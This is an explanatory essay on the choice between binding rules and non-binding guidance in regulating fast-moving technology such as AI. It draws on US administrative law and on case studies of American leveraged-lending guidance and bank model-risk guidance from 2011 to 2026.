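# Binding rules and interpretive guidance in the regulation of fast-moving AI

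## Binding rules, guidance and the case for each

Governments regulate technology with a mixture of binding rules and guidance. A binding rule is a statute, or a regulation that an authority makes under a statute. Breaking it is unlawful and may lead to a penalty. Guidance is a published statement of how an authority reads the law or means to use its discretion, and it creates no legal duties of its own. Banks, drug makers, car manufacturers and airlines are subject to both. The balance matters most when a technology changes faster than a legislature can work. Lawmakers must then either settle technical questions now, in words that will be hard to change, or impose broad duties and let officials work out the details as they learn more. Artificial intelligence is one such technology. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts broad duties on the companies that develop the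 most capable models, and those companies learn much of what the duties mean from documents that are not law.

### One duty, five instruments

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the American law professor Colin Diver asked when an airline pilot should have to stop flying. With some additions, his example can illustrate the whole range of regulatory instruments.

Suppose Congress passes a statute barring anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident from flying a commercial aircraft. The statute binds every pilot, and only Congress can change it. The aviation regulator then issues a regulation under that statute barring anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after his sixtieth birthday. (The real regulator adopted a nearly identical rule in 1959, and its wording had barely changed by 1982.) A pilot of sixty-one who flies a commercial aircraft breaks the law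 however healthy he is, and an inspector needs only his date of birth to prove it.

Now suppose the regulator publishes guidance instead of a regulation, stating that its doctors will normally treat blood pressure above a certain figure as an unreasonable risk. Exceeding that figure does not by itself put a pilot in breach of the law. If the regulator takes action against him, it must still show that he poses an unreasonable risk, and he can dispute this with evidence from his own cardiologist.

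A code of practice is a little less binding. Airlines, pilots' unions and doctors draw up a programme of heart tests with the regulator, and an airline that signs the code and follows it can cite this as evidence that it meets the statutory duty. An airline may take a different approach, but it then has to make its own case that it meets the duty. A voluntary promise is the least binding, as when an airline announces that it will test every pilot twice a year. If the airline quietly stops, it usually suffers only embarrassment, unless another law, such as a ban on misleading customers, covers the announcement.

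The weaker instruments borrow their force from the stronger ones. Repeal the statute and the blood-pressure guidance becomes medical advice.

### What an agency may publish without asking

American agencies usually make regulations through notice and comment. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, requires an agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule, accept written comments from interested people, and issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least thirty days before it takes effect. The same section exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from nearly all of these requirements.

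The Act defines neither "policy statement" nor "interpretive rule". The definitions lawyers use come from a 1947 Justice Department manual, which is the starting point for Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). In a policy statement, an agency tells the public in advance how it proposes to use a discretionary power. In an interpretive rule, it tells the public how it interprets the statutes and regulations it administers. For example, "we will inspect the airlines with the oldest pilots first" is a policy statement, and "we read unreasonable risk to include uncontrolled high blood pressure" is an interpretive rule.

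Everyone agrees that a policy statement should not bind, but the law on interpretive rules is less settled. Some appeals courts have held that an agency must keep an open mind about these too. A larger number let the agency apply an interpretive rule as rigidly as a regulation, reasoning that the duty was already in the statute and the agency has only explained it. Parrillo found that officials and companies may never ask whether a document is a policy statement or an interpretive rule until somebody sues over it. The procedure an agency followed doesn't settle the question either, because agencies sometimes consult when they need not. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observed in its Recommendation 76-5 that many agencies had often taken comments regardless of a document's legal category.

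The European Union separates binding rules from guidance differently. If the pilot law were European, Parliament and Council (the EU's two lawmaking bodies) might write the age of sixty into it and empower the Commission, the EU's executive, to change the number by delegated act. A delegated act is a binding measure that supplements or amends parts of a law, and either Parliament or Council can block it by objecting. The new number would bind every pilot in the EU. Parliament and Council could not block Commission guidelines on the meaning of "unreasonable risk" in this way, but no court would have to accept those guidelines. The Commission can therefore change its interpretation of a duty more freely than the duty itself.

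Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, worked from the Act's negotiating drafts and counted delegated acts among its devices for flexibility, alongside voluntary codes and technical standards. That grouping makes sense for speed but can mislead about legal force, because a company that ignores a delegated act breaks the law. Even so, the paper points out that EU courts take non-binding texts into account, and that supervisors expect firms to follow the European Banking Authority's guidelines to demonstrate compliance.

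### What weight a court gives the agency's reading

The value of guidance depends partly on whether it would hold up in court, and in the United States the Supreme Court recently changed how judges review an agency's reading of a statute. From 1984, under the two-step *Chevron* test, judges first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one they would not have reached themselves. The Court ended that test in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which arose from two disputes over a federal fisheries rule. Judges must now use independent judgment about what a statute means.

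Courts may still consider the agency's view. Under the 1944 case *Skidmore*, the weight of that view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether its position has stayed consistent. Courts give particular respect to a reading that dates from about the time of the statute. Congress can also give an agency discretion outright, for instance by authorising it to set a retirement age. A court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of the grant and reasoned its way to the result, but does not choose the age itself.

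*Loper Bright* probably reduced deference to regulations more than to guidance. Since *United States v. Mead Corp.* in 2001, the Court had largely reserved *Chevron* for readings that agencies adopted with the force of law, so courts were already reviewing most guidance under *Skidmore*. Express grants of power now matter more when a legislature drafts a statute, because gaps no longer pass to the agency by default. Guidance is attractive mainly because an agency can revise it, but each revision reduces the consistency that would help the agency in court.

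How much weight *Skidmore* deference carries in practice is not yet clear. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) describe it as one factor courts weigh, which never lets an agency control the outcome as *Chevron* did, though they think a generous version would still matter greatly in litigation. Jacobi and Mickel looked at the first seven months after *Loper Bright* and found considerable favour for agency readings. Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reported a similar assessment from the Justice Department, which has an interest in publicising its wins. Some of this favour may come from judges who still defer as they did under *Chevron* but now cite *Skidmore*. In one 2024 immigration case, an appeals court held that a federal board was "entitled" to *Skidmore* deference, and a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency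 Leeway After Chevron’s End* objected that the judges were using it to replace *Chevron*.

A related question, how far courts must follow an official body's commentary on its own rules, is also open. The Supreme Court's *Beaird v. United States* (2025) concerns the federal Sentencing Commission's commentary on its sentencing guidelines. Under a 1993 precedent, the commentary is authoritative unless it conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or the guideline itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance*. The Justice Department sided with the defendant and asked the justices to set aside the lower court's decision, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the precedent. It heard argument on October 13, 2026, and had not ruled by early December. Some justices worried that thousands of prisoners would ask for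 new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*.

### Precise or vague, binding or not

Whether a text is precise and whether it is binding are separate choices, and the pilot example includes every combination of the two. People often talk as if "rule" meant a text that is both precise and binding, and "guidance" meant one that is loose and optional.

| | Precise | Vague |
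|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Nobody may fly after his sixtieth birthday | Nobody may fly if he poses an unreasonable risk |
| **Not binding** | The regulator will normally treat blood pressure above a stated figure as an unreasonable risk | Airlines should keep their pilots' health under review |

The economic literature on "rules versus standards" is about wording and timing, and has little to do with legal force. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow calls a law a rule if officials give it content before people act, and a standard if a judge or regulator does so afterwards. He separates the timing from how detailed the content is, and does so again in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Under these definitions, guidance is a hybrid, because it gives a standard content before people act, but a court may later give that standard different content.

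Diver's own contribution was to show that "precise" covers several virtues. He compared the age limit and the "unreasonable risk" test with a third wording, a set of tables that would disqualify pilots by every combination of age, experience, weight, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors. He judged all three on transparency (whether everyone understands the words the same way), accessibility (whether people can apply the rule without great effort) and congruence (whether it produces the results the policymaker wanted). The age limit is transparent but grounds many pilots who should still be flying. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones fairly well, but applying them would take a lot of work. The "unreasonable risk" test seems to match the policy, but two officials can apply it to the same pilot and disagree. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve its problem,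 because somebody then has to define the exceptions and faces the same difficulties.

Diver then turned to costs. A precise rule costs more to write, because the drafters need more information and because exact lines bring disagreements into the open. A vague one costs more to apply, because each case can start a new argument. In an invented example, a precise rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 each time it is applied, while a vague standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 each time. The precise rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $90,000 per decision, so it pays for itself after 100 decisions, or two and a half years at 40 decisions a year.

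If a technology moves so fast that the rule goes out of date every two years, the rule never reaches the break-even point. Guidance can avoid this problem, but it has its own costs. Suppose the regulator keeps the vague standard and publishes precise guidance under it for $4 million a version, because it still has to do the research but skips the formal procedure. Suppose also that people follow the guidance in three decisions out of four and dispute the fourth at the full cost of $100,000.

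| Ten years, 400 decisions | Writing | Applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard alone | $1m | $40m | $41m |
| Precise rule that lasts | $10m | $4m | $14m |
| Precise rule, five versions | $50m | $4m | $54m |
| Vague standard with five versions of guidance | $21m | $13m | $34m |

For a stable subject, the binding rule is the cheapest option by a wide margin. For a fast-moving one, guidance is cheapest as long as compliance stays above about 56 percent. Below that, the bare standard is cheaper, and if nobody follows the guidance, its total cost rises to $61 million, the highest in the comparison.

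The table omits the harm done by wrong answers, which Diver thought could outweigh the other factors. A precise rule gives wrong answers in cases its drafters did not foresee, and a vague rule does so when the people applying it misread it. Redrafting cannot remove both kinds of error. He expected the balance to differ by subject. Conduct that is harmful and easy to hide, such as overfishing, calls for precise rules. Licensing decisions tend to rest on looser wording, since the official is predicting how something large and complicated will turn out. He also expected bodies with many members to favour open-ended wording because it requires less agreement. A broad duty in an AI statute may therefore reflect legislators' humility about the technology, or only their failure to agree on the details.

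### The dispute over guidance

Defenders of guidance start from the fact that companies ask for it. Regulations leave many questions open, and a firm planning a product wants to know what the regulator thinks before it spends the money. By the estimates Parrillo cites, an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times the page count of its regulations. A former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration told him, "I cannot imagine a world without guidance." Guidance is also easy to correct. If a regulation sets the maximum age for pilots at sixty and that turns out to be wrong, the regulator has to go through notice and comment again, while good pilots sit at home or bad ones keep flying. It could correct the same number in guidance within weeks. That is a strong argument for using guidance where nobody yet knows the right answer.

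Some critics think guidance is too weak. A company with money at stake can ignore it, as Larsson and colleagues note of voluntary frameworks generally. The ease of correcting guidance is also a drawback, because an agency that can issue a document without public comment can ordinarily withdraw it the same way. A new administration can immediately drop its predecessor's interpretation, leaving a firm that rebuilt its compliance department around it with little recourse.

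Others think guidance is too strong. The law lets agencies issue it without consultation on the understanding that companies can propose a different approach, and that an official with the power to approve it will consider it fairly. If officials apply the document rigidly and companies are afraid to depart from it, the agency has in effect made a regulation without hearing from the people it binds. American courts have struggled to police this, partly because they look mainly at the wording ("shall" or "may") and much less at how officials behave. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, called the inquiry "quite difficult and confused" in 2014. In November 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions issued a memorandum against "improper guidance documents" at the Justice Department. Parrillo's interviews with 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups suggest that the critics are right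 about some regulatory schemes and wrong about others.

There is also a case for issuing no guidance and relying on broad binding law to cover new circumstances. Larsson and colleagues point out that Sweden still runs its contract law on a 1915 statute, though its drafters could not have imagined how people now make contracts. But courts had a century to fill in that statute through their decisions, and a company releasing a new AI model every few months cannot wait that long. Larsson and colleagues conclude that flexibility is unavoidable in a law about AI and makes the law less predictable for the people subject to it.

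The choice between binding rules and guidance cannot be settled in general, because the same kind of document can be ignored in one industry and treated as binding in another. The differences are mostly a matter of record. The relevant facts include how often and by what procedure the guidance changed, and whether it improved or was dropped when the government changed. They also include what happened to companies that did not follow the guidance, and who saw the drafts, who asked for changes and who got them.

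## Leveraged-loan guidance for American banks, 2013 to 2025

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company whose debts are already large compared with its earnings, or will be once it has the money. Private equity firms use these loans to buy companies. For example, a firm might buy a manufacturer that earns $100 million a year before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA, a rough measure of cash earnings) and have the manufacturer borrow $500 million towards the price, leaving it with debt of five times its EBITDA. A few banks arrange the loan, keep some of it and syndicate the rest, meaning they sell it to other banks and investment funds. The arranging banks collect fees, but they risk that the manufacturer won't repay, or that buyers will disappear before the banks have sold the rest of the loan, as happened to a number of banks in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

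Federal law lets supervisors act against a bank for "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase about as open as "unreasonable risk" in the pilots example. Three agencies apply this standard. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the holding companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks.

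### What the agencies asked for in March 2013

In 2013 the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC replaced their 2001 guidance on leveraged lending with a longer document, the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. They had consulted on a draft and received 16 comment letters, most of them broadly favourable, and they granted some of the requests. They agreed that a healthy borrower whose finances later deteriorated (a "fallen angel") should not count as leveraged unless the bank renegotiated the loan. They also narrowed an expectation that banks assess the private equity firm behind every deal, applying it only where the bank was counting on that firm to rescue the loan. They refused to exempt companies with strong ("investment-grade") credit ratings, because they thought careful management of leveraged loans should cover the best borrowers too.

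The agencies left each bank to write its own definition of a leveraged loan, and listed features that definitions in the industry often contained. These included the purpose of the loan, such as a buyout, and total debt above four times EBITDA or senior debt (the part that the borrower must repay first) above three times. Several commenters feared that examiners would treat these figures as a bright line. The agencies kept the figures but replied that every bank should choose its own measures.

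The agencies also wrote that total debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". They said supervisors commonly accept a borrower as able to repay if it can pay off all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years. The manufacturer in the example would probably pass this test. At 8 percent interest, it pays $40 million a year on its $500 million of debt. If taxes and new equipment take another $20 million, it has $40 million a year left for repayment, or $280 million over seven years, which is more than half the debt. If the private equity firm had loaded it with $700 million instead, interest would take $56 million and leave $24 million a year, or $168 million over seven years. That is well short of the $350 million needed to repay half the debt, even allowing for the interest the company saves as the debt shrinks.

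The agencies described the document as guidance and "not a rulemaking action", and it set no penalties. Its strongest warning was that weak risk management at a bank with a lot of leveraged lending could contribute to a finding of unsafe and unsound practices. In other respects it resembled a regulation. The agencies called its contents "minimum expectations" and set a compliance date two months away. They estimated that 75 institutions would together spend about 86,000 hours building the necessary systems and 78,000 hours a year running them. LSTA (2013) reported that the American Bankers Association and the Loan Syndications and Trading Association asked for twelve months to comply.

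### The answers of November 2014

About nineteen months later the agencies issued 26 questions and answers with a press release, without seeking public comment. The Federal Reserve published them as *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. In many of the answers, the agencies reassured banks that no single number was decisive. Debt of six times EBITDA was not a strict limit, though loans above it might attract more scrutiny. A borrower that could not repay half its debt in seven years might still be acceptable if it had, for example, plenty of cash or a committed sponsor.

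Other answers removed choices that the 2013 text had seemed to leave to the banks. A bank could not limit its definition of leveraged lending to buyouts and similar deals, and had to include at least the kinds of borrower that the debt markets treated as leveraged in each industry it lent to. The expectations applied equally to loans that a bank intended to sell in full, and the agencies promised to look closely at attempts to evade the expectations.

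In the fifth answer, which probably mattered most, the agencies wrote that they "have criticized institutions that originate non-pass leveraged loans" and that making such loans was inconsistent with safe and sound lending. Supervisors grade loans as pass, special mention, substandard, doubtful or loss, and a "non-pass" loan is one graded below pass. Under the 2013 text, examiners would usually give a poor grade to a loan that the borrower could repay only by borrowing again. So although the repayment yardstick was optional on paper, a bank that arranged a loan its borrower could not pay down had reason to expect a poor grade on the first day, and then a supervisory criticism, which is an examiner's formal finding that the bank must correct something.

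Examiners regularly reviewed each bank's policies, limits and computer systems, and then tested individual loans. Much of this took place in the Shared National Credit programme, in which the three agencies jointly review large loans shared by several institutions. Examiners could also compare leveraged lending across a group of banks at once.

Supervisory findings are confidential, so the public record does not show which banks regulators criticized, for which loans, or how the banks responded. The law firm Mayer Brown, which advises lenders, wrote in December 2025 that regulators had enforced the guidance "severely", through supervisory letters and "coercive meetings with banking groups". The description is partisan, but the agencies confirmed its substance in their fifth answer.

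### What banks did

Economists in the Federal Reserve system have measured the response twice, with different data. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, first circulated in 2017, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) used DealScan, a commercial database of syndicated loans. Each bank had its own definition of a leveraged loan, so there was no official list to work from. They sorted loans by price instead, because lenders charge weaker borrowers more, and set the cut-off at 200 basis points (two percentage points) over the benchmark interest rate. This method is consistent across lenders, but it may miss some risky loans when investors are eager for them and their interest rates fall.

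The paper divides lenders into three groups: the large banks that the Fed supervises most closely, all other banks, and nonbanks. Nonbanks are firms such as finance companies and investment firms that lend without taking insured deposits and that bank examiners do not visit. Comparing the groups helps separate the effect of the guidance from other changes in the market. A drop in companies' demand for leveraged loans should have reduced lending by all three groups, while the guidance should have caused the most closely supervised banks to lose market share to the others.

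Banks' leveraged lending rose after the guidance was issued in March 2013. The most closely supervised banks cut back only after the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions about it in November 2014. They then lost 11.0 percentage points of market share by number of loans and 5.4 points by dollar volume, which suggests that they gave up mainly smaller deals. The guidance had much less effect on other banks, and nonbanks gained share.

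Nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the extra lending. If so, some of the risk that had left the banks came back through their loans to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks used laxer lending standards than banks. They concluded that the guidance reduced leveraged lending by banks, but that its effect on the safety of the whole financial system was much less clear.

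Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, used supervisors' quarterly Shared National Credit data from late 2009 to the third quarter of 2015. The data come from 18 banks that account for about 90 percent of the market, and include the arranging bank's internal grade for each borrower. The economists could translate these grades into standard credit ratings for ten of the banks, and they counted loans rated BB or lower as speculative, their stand-in for leveraged. They calculated the proportion of each lender's new term loans (loans for a fixed sum and period) that were speculative, and controlled for market conditions such as interest rates, stock-market volatility and investors' appetite for junk bonds.

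They too found no reduction after the 2013 guidance. The proportion of speculative loans at banks rose in the first quarter after it took effect. After the 2014 answers it fell by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on how many quarters they included. The fall was larger at foreign banks than at American ones in the full sample, but the difference mostly vanished among the most active lenders. Most of the reduction came from loans rated BB or B. They found no effect from either document on the weakest loans, those rated CCC or lower.

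Kim and colleagues found the response concentrated at the most closely supervised banks, while Calem and colleagues found it both at banks subject to the Fed's annual stress tests and at those that were not. Both results could be right, because the two studies grouped banks differently. Calem and colleagues also found little effect on nonbanks, which seems to contradict the migration that Kim and colleagues reported. But Calem and colleagues measured the mix of loans within each lender, and over 90 percent of nonbanks' syndicated lending was already speculative. A fund that makes only leveraged loans can double in size without changing its mix. Their data also left out loans that nonbanks had arranged themselves, which would have included some of the lending that moved. The market-share evidence is therefore the better guide to whether lending moved.

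Neither paper can fully separate the effect of the 2014 answers' wording from that of the examinations taking place around the same time. Calem and colleagues suggested that the answers may have concluded a long exchange between banks and supervisors. Banks that had already been criticized in private may have been adjusting anyway. Even so, the two teams, using different data and definitions of a leveraged loan, both found that the original guidance, with its compliance date and minimum expectations, did not reduce leveraged lending, and that the decline came after the agencies had told banks which loans would bring criticism.

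### The dispute over whether it was a rule

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, whether the agencies should have sent the guidance to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to report each new rule to both houses and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then pass a resolution striking the rule down, and opponents cannot filibuster the resolution in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act to Two Guidance* (2017) explains that the Act defines "rule" more broadly than the law that requires notice and comment. An agency may therefore have to send Congress a policy statement that it could issue without public comment.

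GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) concluded on October 19 that the guidance was a general statement of policy, as the agencies believed, but also a rule under the Act. The agencies had never submitted it to Congress. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017), this was the eighth time since 1996 that GAO had found an unreported agency document to be a rule. The law firm expected wider consequences, because bank supervisors had rarely sent Congress any of their guidance.

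GAO had no power to cancel the guidance. Lawyers could argue that it had never taken effect because it had never gone to Congress, but the agencies had always said it was not binding, so it is unclear what difference this would make. The guidance did lose political support. By Mayer Brown's account, the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, said publicly in February 2018 that banks need not follow it as long as they had enough capital. The other two agencies made no such announcement, and the text stayed in place.

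In September 2018 the three agencies and two other financial regulators issued a joint statement on supervisory guidance in general. They said that guidance does not have the force of law, that they would not bring enforcement actions over it, and that examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" it. They also said they would limit their use of numerical thresholds in guidance, apparently in response to complaints about the six-times figure.

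The statement was itself only guidance, so later officials could have withdrawn it at any time. That November, two bank trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, petitioned the agencies to put it into binding regulations and, among other things, to limit supervisory criticism to breaches of law. In early 2021 the agencies adopted binding rules but refused to limit criticism to breaches of law. Under the rules, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance. This applies to formal penalties and to the private findings through which examiners had enforced the leveraged-lending guidance. Examiners can still criticise a practice as unsafe or unsound, and can use guidance to illustrate safe practice.

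An examiner who thinks a loan is too risky can no longer write that the bank departed from the guidance, but can make the same objection by writing that the borrower has no realistic means of repaying. In November 2025, according to Mayer Brown, members of the House Financial Services Committee complained that examiners had kept enforcing the leveraged-lending guidance even after the GAO decision and the 2021 rules. The members were arguing for the guidance to be withdrawn, and their claim is hard to check because examiners' findings are confidential. It is still plausible, because a bank that will see the same examiners next year has reason to follow their known preferences, whatever the guidance's legal status.

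### The withdrawal and the reasons for it

On December 5, 2025, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the 2013 guidance and the 2014 answers, effective immediately. In the joint statement, OCC (2025) said the guidance had been too restrictive and had kept banks from applying their ordinary risk management to these loans. It said banks had lost significant market share to nonbanks, which pushed the lending outside the reach of supervisors. It also said the guidance had covered loans it was not meant to cover, such as those to investment-grade companies, and that the agencies had never sent it to Congress.

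The claim about nonbanks has the best evidence behind it. Kim and colleagues found a shift toward nonbanks at the most closely supervised banks, as the theory of heavy-handed supervision would predict. But the measured loss was 5.4 points of market share by volume, and the paper covers only the first years of the guidance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pointed to the growth of private credit, now a trillion-dollar market of loans from nonbank firms, as a sign that regulators have overburdened banks, Banking Dive reported. The guidance may have contributed to that growth, but the study cannot show that it caused a decade of it, much of which took place after the head of the OCC had told banks they could disregard the guidance.

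A fall in banks' share was also partly intended, because the agencies had wanted banks to make fewer loans that borrowers could not repay. Whether it mattered that other lenders made those loans depends on who bears the losses, and the evidence supports both sides. If nonbanks fund themselves with bank loans, as Kim and colleagues found, then supervisors had pushed the risk out of view without removing it. That is an argument for withdrawing the guidance, but equally for watching bank loans to nonbanks more closely. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, noted that some of these firms are highly indebted and have deep connections to the banking system. Under the 2025 statement, each bank's own definition should help it track such indirect exposure, but the statement does not mention that this exposure had grown.

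The complaint about investment-grade companies does not fit the record, because in 2012 the agencies received a request to exempt those borrowers and rejected it with reasons. They may have been wrong to do so, but the result did not surprise them. They could also have corrected their failure to submit the guidance to Congress at any time after 2017, so withdrawing it was a choice about its content.

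The OCC and FDIC replaced the 2013 guidance with eight general principles. Much of the content is similar, and one principle, on buying a share in another bank's loan, closely follows a passage from 2013, but the new principles omit the numbers.

| | March 2013 | November 2014 | December 2025 (OCC and FDIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a leveraged loan | Each bank writes its own; common markers are three times EBITDA for senior debt and four times for total debt | Each bank writes its own, but it must cover borrowers that the debt markets treat as leveraged | Each bank writes its own |
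| High debt | Above six times EBITDA raises concerns in most industries | Six times is not a bright line, but may bring extra scrutiny | No figure |
| Repayment | All senior secured debt or half of total debt in five to seven years is evidence of capacity | Failing this does not automatically mean a poor grade | "A reasonable period" |
| Loans with a poor grade at the start | Banks should have sound standards | Examiners have criticised banks that make them | Not mentioned |

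Banks were thus left with little more than the standard itself, which gave them more freedom but made it harder to predict what an examiner would object to. The two agencies withdrew the guidance without a comment period but promised to use notice and comment for any replacement. They have since reduced the role of examiners more generally. Standards the agencies completed in August 2026 direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to abandon recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, warning that they could hamper oversight as AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

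The Fed did not join the withdrawal. White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* reported at the time that it had taken no action. The Fed's covering letter to examiners and banks, *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), was still on its website in July 2026. The Fed had updated the page to say that examinations no longer consider risks to a bank's reputation, a change made in June 2025, but had not added a notice of withdrawal. A 2021 Fed rule still bars its examiners from criticising a bank for not complying with the letter.

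The split can leave parts of the same company under different guidance. Most of the largest American banks have a national charter, so the OCC supervises the bank, while the Fed supervises its holding company and, through that company, affiliates such as its securities firm. Under the 2014 answers, which the Fed has not withdrawn either, the 2013 guidance also covers a holding company's nonbank subsidiaries. A bank can therefore set its own limits on a buyout loan under the eight principles of 2025, while the securities firm that helps sell the loan remains subject to the 2013 guidance, including its figure of six times EBITDA.

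## Model risk guidance for American banks, 2011 to 2026

In 2011, two years before the leveraged-loan guidance, the Fed and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covered a subject much closer to AI, the mathematical models that banks use to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Fed letter that went out with it. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter text that leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf.

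Model risk is the chance of loss or other harm when a bank bases decisions on a flawed model or misuses a sound one. Errors can enter through the data, the mathematics or the software. Misuse can be as simple as using a car loan model for loans to restaurants.

### A scoring model under the 2011 guidance

The two agencies defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into an estimate. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), summarises what the agencies expected of banks.

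Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which applicants for a $20,000 car loan will default within two years. People who did not build the model, and who gain nothing if it passes, then validate it. They first assess its conceptual soundness by asking whether published research and industry practice support the choice of variables, whether the data resemble the bank's own customers, and whether someone unfamiliar with the model could follow the documentation. They notice that the developers used loans from three prosperous years and record this as a limitation.

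The bank starts using the model and keeps monitoring it. After two years, the period the model forecasts, the validators back-test it by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of 10,000 loans that the developers had never seen.

| Risk band | Loans | Defaults forecast | Actual defaults | Excess over forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 55 (1.1%) | 10% |
| Medium | 3,000 | 90 (3%) | 96 (3.2%) | 7% |
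| High | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 240 (12%) | 50% |

The bank had decided in advance to accept an excess of up to 25 percent, so the high-risk band fails. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 80 defaults, because if borrowers default independently, the count would usually fall within about 24 of the forecast. The model still ranks applicants in the right order, so the bank could still use it to choose which applicants to review more closely. But if the bank also uses it to set interest rates, it is charging its riskiest customers too little. At a loss of $10,000 per default, the 80 extra defaults cost $800,000. Under the guidance, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model, tell senior managers about the problem, and perhaps restrict the model's use in the meantime.

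The agencies said models need "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Such criticism takes incentives, competence and influence. A car-loan department, for example, has little incentive to challenge a model that underestimates defaults, because the model lets it make more loans. The agencies warned that people who use a model seldom question results that favour them. They also asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, review each one at least once a year, and hold purchased models to the same standard as their own.

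### How examiners applied it

The FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance in June 2017, but did not expect to apply it to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. In 2021 the three agencies explained how its principles related to the systems that banks use to detect money laundering. They said that whether such a system was a model depended on the bank, and that a simple tool flagging transactions on a single factor was not one. They also called the guidance "nonbinding". According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 text did not say this. It referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", and the agencies had told all banks to bring their policies into line with those expectations.

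It is hard to establish how strictly examiners held banks to those expectations, because their findings are confidential and model validation, unlike leveraged lending, does not show up in market data. Some indirect official evidence comes from 2025, when the OCC told community banks that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation, a statement quoted in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The 2011 text had called for an annual review, which can be much less work than a full validation. The OCC probably made the statement because some bankers or examiners had read the guidance as requiring annual validation.

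In a letter on November 21, 2025, fifteen Republican members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by its chairman, French Hill, asked the three agencies to withdraw their guidance on leveraged lending, model risk and third-party risk (the risk of relying on outside suppliers). They also asked for the withdrawal of a 2023 OCC bulletin that discouraged venture loans to young companies. On model risk, they focused on a footnote in the 2011 guidance, which said that methods outside its definition of a model should still go through "a rigorous control process". The members wrote that examiners had treated this as meaning compliance with the guidance. If so, a bank gained little by showing that a tool was not a model.

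The letter gave no examples, and its signatories wanted the guidance gone. But bankers made similar complaints. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying that the guidance had caused "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate. The signatories also pointed out that GAO had concluded in 2019 that SR 11-7, like the leveraged-loan guidance, was a rule that should have been submitted to Congress.

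### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement on money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is called SR 26-2 at the Fed and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

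| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind them are out |
| Tools outside the definition | "A rigorous control process" | Controls that the bank chooses under its own risk management |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to size and use of models; from 2017 the FDIC largely exempted those under $1 billion | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets |
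| Review | Each model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence | Detailed advice, including on validators' pay | "Sufficient independence" for objective criticism |
| Board of directors | Board or its delegates approve policies and review them yearly | "Clear roles and responsibilities" |
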